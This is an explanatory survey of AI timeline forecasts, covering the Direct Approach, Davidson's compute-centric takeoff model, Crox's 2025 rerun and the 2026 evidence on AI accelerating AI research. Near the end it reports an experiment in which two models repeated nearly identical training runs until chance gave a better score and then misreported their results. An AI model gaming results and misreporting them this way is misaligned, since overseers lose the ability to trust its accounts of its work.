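The threshold of 0.8 × ln 9 comes from Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula, which accounts for the judge being confidently wrong a tenth of the time. These errors lower the average evidence when the judge decides.

The Direct Approach's main example requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, very close to the middle of Cotra's distribution, about 10³⁵ FLOP, although the two methods have almost nothing in common. The two forecasts differ in their growth rates. The largest training run of 2023 used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year from there, it would pass the Direct Approach's requirement in about 2032, and Cotra's in nearly the same year.

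### The published forecast

Epoch AI turned the Direct Approach into a forecast by running many simulations, each with different values for the compute requirement, spending, chips and algorithms. The revised version gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2025, a 50% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084.

The median had been about 2036 before October 2023, when Epoch changed two inputs. It raised the 80% range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, and slightly raised the range for algorithmic progress. The old spending range was based on the largest training runs, while the new one was based on all significant runs. That choice was debatable, since transformative AI would presumably need a very large run. Events have supported it, though, as costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year amount to 250% growth, just above the top of the new range.

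Epoch also lowered the requirement directly. Imitating humans well enough to fool an expert should be sufficient for transformative AI, but a cheaper route may exist, so the method gives an upper bound. To get a central estimate, Epoch moved every value closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. This cuts the requirement in the example from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which 12-fold growth would reach in 2029. (Epoch made a separate adjustment for the fact that runs of 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.)

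Epoch says the output does not represent the authors' overall views, and the two authors' own forecasts are later. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* puts Barnett's median for AI pushing economic growth above 5% a year at roughly 2035 to 2040. The podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gives Besiroglu's timeline as 2045 or later.

### Objections to the method

A model could learn to write convincing scientific papers without being able to do the experiments they report, so fooling a judge may not require competence at science. Barnett and Besiroglu can answer that their judge may use any tools and take unlimited time, and so should eventually detect a fabricated result. But such a judge is much better than someone who only reads the text, which makes the slowdown factor very hard to estimate.

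The mathematics also assumes that a long enough sample of text reveals the statistics of the whole. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, wondered whether this holds for papers with novel findings, which differ from what came before. He also disliked the constant slowdown factor, since judges who knew they were slow could correct for it. He thought people were more likely to misread some of the evidence. Still, he called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

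The example extrapolates the scaling law far beyond Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to demonstrate it, which had 70 billion parameters and used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The example needs over ten orders of magnitude more compute and more than a million times as much text. Better algorithms would reduce both figures, but nobody knows whether the law holds that far. The law also describes internet text, and scientific writing may follow a different one.

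In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues at Epoch tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit of the scaling law, using data points they recovered from a chart in the paper. The published constants fitted the points badly, and the stated precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done around 400. In Epoch's new fit, loss falls faster as data grows, with β at about 0.37. The example then needs about 10³² FLOP, some 300 times less than before. At 12-fold annual growth, this brings the date forward by a little over two years.

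The slowdown factor and the required length of text are the weakest inputs, because both came from polls of Epoch's own staff. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown were about 10 and 290, and going from one to the other is enough to move the requirement by almost ten orders of magnitude, or nine years of growth. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for identifying its author quickly and accurately. Being able to test an input this way is an advantage over biological anchors, since no comparable experiment could show which of Cotra's anchors was right. The five-sevenths adjustment is harder to defend, because Epoch gives a reason for lowering the bound but none for that particular fraction.

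### What tournament forecasters would have put in

We can test the other inputs with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and debate questions about catastrophic risks. Some questions covered training costs and algorithmic progress, so Rose Hadshar and the institute put the answers into the 2023 version of the Direct Approach, as it stood before its October revision.

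| Inputs | Median for TAI | Model's chance by 2070 | Forecasters' own chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 2036 | 76% | – |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

Growth in spending made the most difference. At the time, Epoch assumed growth of 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was about 6–11% and the experts' about 6–20%. Some forecasters argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that rapid growth could not last. They were badly wrong. Epoch later estimated that GPT-4, trained that summer, had cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters gave for the largest current run, and spending has since more than tripled each year. The model's medians of 2052 and 2065 therefore deserve little weight.

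Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions, so their own probabilities are a separate matter. Superforecasters gave a 3% chance, and experts 10%, that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2100, so their medians for this demanding milestone lie beyond the end of the century. Their answers were not fully consistent, as both groups gave such growth a slightly higher chance by 2070 than by 2100. For AI that can cheaply replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation, superforecasters gave a higher chance of 13% by 2070, and experts 25%.

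## What happens to the date when AI speeds up AI research?

In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, chips and algorithms improve along steady trends, whether people or AI systems do the research. Tom Davidson expected progress to accelerate before AGI arrived, because weaker AI systems would already be doing part of the research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added this feedback to Cotra's model.

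He mainly studied "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of that, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

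### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's basic estimate divides a distance by a speed, with both measured in orders of magnitude:

> takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ yearly growth in effective compute

The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

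The evidence for this number is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparing human brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If that relationship held for much larger differences, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, which is probably enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. A network ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be only two orders of magnitude.

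The argument from brains depends on measuring intelligence on a single scale. But AI may be very good at some tasks long before it can do others, which would widen the gap between partial and full automation. On the other hand, the tasks within a job depend on one another, so automating a fifth of the job can be almost as hard as automating all of it.

### From eight years to three

Davidson began with a toy model in which nobody uses AI for research. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can keep increasing the share of the world's AI chips used for one training run. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 0.4. The average is roughly 0.5, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross.

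He then built a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. It includes more of the obstacles to turning money into progress, which alone would lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. Letting AI contribute to that progress shortens takeoff to about five years.

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks in chip research, algorithm research and the wider economy. Research speeds up, and a richer economy spends more on chips. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, and AI can do more tasks. Davidson also assumes that once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its potential and raise their spending faster.

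If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, yearly output rises by a factor between

> 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research field. People can then do twice as much of the other half, so output doubles if AI merely keeps pace. Developers can run many copies of the AI, which will do far more than keep pace, but the human half then limits total output. Under Davidson's guess at the strength of this bottleneck, the extra AI work multiplies output by at most another factor of four, or eight in total.

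Automating 20% of tasks gives a factor between 1.25 and about 2. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI research will be running 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time AI can automate 20% of the wider economy. He gets the higher figure by assuming that AI research is easier to automate than other work and will be 40% automated by then.

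Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The median takeoff was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is shorter than five years partly because he threw out combinations of inputs under which AI would already have been automating a noticeable part of the economy. That lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work.

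AI progress can be this fast without a sudden leap. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares the forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too steep to ski safely.

### Why the median moved from 2053 to 2043

Davidson's median for AGI is 2043. He gives Cotra's as 2053, a year later than the usual figure. Both forecasts use almost the same training requirements. Davidson took Cotra's distribution, raised it tenfold because AGI is a harder target than TAI, and reduced the probability that training would need more compute than evolution used.

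Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and another two to higher spending. He let spending on the largest training run keep doubling roughly every three years past Cotra's cap, until it reached about 1% of world output.

Davidson also allowed developers to make up for a smaller training run by running the finished model for longer on each task. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Allowing this tradeoff brings the date forward by about five years with best-guess inputs. Other parts of Davidson's model delay AGI, so the total is ten years rather than thirteen.

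For a fixed AGI training requirement, a wider gap between the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks and the compute needed for AGI makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10³² FLOP. If the gap is six, it needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, so useful AI assistants arrive years earlier and have longer to speed up the rest of the work.

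### The 2025 rerun

Davidson had kept Cotra's cautious rate of algorithmic progress, and he noted that a more aggressive one would bring AGI two to five years closer. In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer inputs. Crox started from the online version, which gives 2040 for full automation when every input is at its best guess. (The 2043 figure is the median of the random runs.)

Crox raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times a year, as Epoch AI had measured, and lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

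The lower requirement came from a judgment that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox estimated that these systems embodied about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, AI needs roughly six orders of magnitude more compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating 100%, so a system at 2.5% needs a little over five more.

| Growth in effective compute | Training requirement | Full automation |
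|---|---|---|
| Original | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's rates | 10³⁶ FLOP | Late 2034 |
| Original | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's rates | 2 × 10³² FLOP | Late 2028 |

The two changes save about five and eight years separately but only eleven together, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

Crox also built three scenarios by hand, with full automation in about 2028, 2026 and 2035. The widely quoted date of 2030 is roughly the mean of these dates, not the model's median forecast for AGI.

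These results contradict Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten that Epoch AI's numbers move the date in Davidson's model to 2030. Correcting the growth rates alone explains only about half of the change and gives late 2034, close to the 2033 that a similar correction gave for Cotra's model. To get to 2030 or earlier, Crox also had to lower the training requirement, which Epoch AI's growth measurements can't justify.

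The share of research that AI could automate in 2024 has little effect on the date. Had Crox chosen 1%, the requirement would have been about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which delays the date by less than half a year at 12-fold growth. The assumed compute gap between automating 1% and 100% of research, which is still Davidson's guess, matters more. Crox's late scenario widens it from six orders of magnitude to eight, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP and delays the date by about two and a half years even if growth never slows.

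Alexander and Crox also give different growth rates for effective compute, 10.7 times a year and 12 times a year respectively, but the difference is mostly rounding. Both multiply a threefold gain in algorithms a year by Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute, which Alexander puts at 3.6 times a year and Crox at about 4. Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 9.7 years at Alexander's rate and 9.3 at Crox's.

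The rates they attribute to the older forecasts are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5 matches Cotra's long-run assumptions. Alexander's 3.6 may include the burst of spending that Cotra expected before 2025, or it may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for physical compute.

### Objections to the model

The simulation puts each new AI system to work immediately. Real companies take time to adopt technology, and Davidson expects it to take about ten years to go from AI actually doing 20% of the economy's tasks to doing more than 95%. He expects much shorter delays inside AI companies, where there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations. Adoption is still relevant to the AGI date, though, because a training run takes months and the online model seems to update its largest run continuously.

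Davidson adjusted for these delays using his own judgment. He generally made takeoff about 30% longer, but he also added about ten percentage points to the chance that it lasts less than a year, in case AI improves in a sudden jump. His median stayed at three years.

Davidson's takeoff model does not account for the supply of training data. Training compute and algorithms improve quickly every year, but the supply of high-quality data does not, so a shortage could delay AGI. If developers can make good training data cheaply, takeoff could instead be faster than the model predicts.

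A more basic problem is that the model places all cognitive tasks on one smooth curve, ordered by how much compute they need. Nobody has measured this curve. Critics who altered the code behind it found that small changes could move the dates substantially. Crox's rerun depends on the curve even more than the original did, because it infers the compute needed for the hardest tasks from performance on the easiest few percent.

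Another disputed input is how much adding researchers speeds up research. Davidson sets it to 0.7, which means that doubling the effort makes research about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7). One reviewer who argued for later dates lowered it to 0.1, which delayed full automation in the model by about five years. That value is extreme, since even ten times the effort would speed up research by only a quarter. But Davidson ranks this input third in importance for the speed of takeoff, so a moderate change would matter too.

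### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, but the overall pace of progress barely changes until 2028. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the automation forecast was about right or too low, and that progress has sped up earlier than Crox expected.

Programming has changed most. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI. But Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that work other than coding can become a strict bottleneck. If that other work used to take half of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, even instant coding would at most double their useful output.

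The most direct evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of AI tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

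That estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%.

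If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both compute and algorithms, and AI is accelerating only the algorithms, so these must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if compute and labor matter equally, labor must grow by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she puts the increase in labor at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

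In Davidson's formula, a tenfold gain means that AI has automated between 54% and 90% of research tasks. METR would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast. In that case, Cotra's reasoning would give a gain of a little over two, and the formula would still imply that AI has automated roughly 20% or more of tasks. This calculation is rough and rests on several assumptions, but it suggests that Crox's 20% is cautious.

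Forecasters who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

AI does much worse when it carries out a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then reported the results misleadingly.

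Newer models did better but had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. It still did not match the original, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. One paper is weak evidence about AI research in general, but the experiment tests judgment and persistence, which coding tests leave out.

Automation has also advanced quickly outside AI research. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of online freelance projects such as architecture and video animation, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, and the best two scored 65% on average. Both results suggest that Davidson's 20% threshold is no longer far off, though neither measures the share of the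 economy's tasks that AI could automate.

High automation today is not enough to predict when full automation will arrive. Even if AI already does most of the programming at a leading company, the remaining tasks, such as choosing what to investigate and noticing that a result is spurious, may need far more compute or a different kind of training. Davidson meant his gap to capture this difficulty, and we can learn more from the 2026 evidence about how AI crosses the early part of the gap than about how wide the gap is.

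### Two later models

Epoch AI's GATE, published in 2025, keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can automate. It replaces his "wake-up" rule, which he admitted was makeshift, with investors who weigh the cost of more chips and research today against the output they expect from automation later. Epoch AI presents GATE more as a tool for exploring scenarios than as a forecast of a particular year.

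The AI Futures Project's model, updated in December 2025, keeps the feedback from AI to AI research but focuses on software. It extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, instead of estimating a training requirement from the brain. The task length at which AI starts to seriously improve itself is still a guess. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expected this to happen once AI could handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months.
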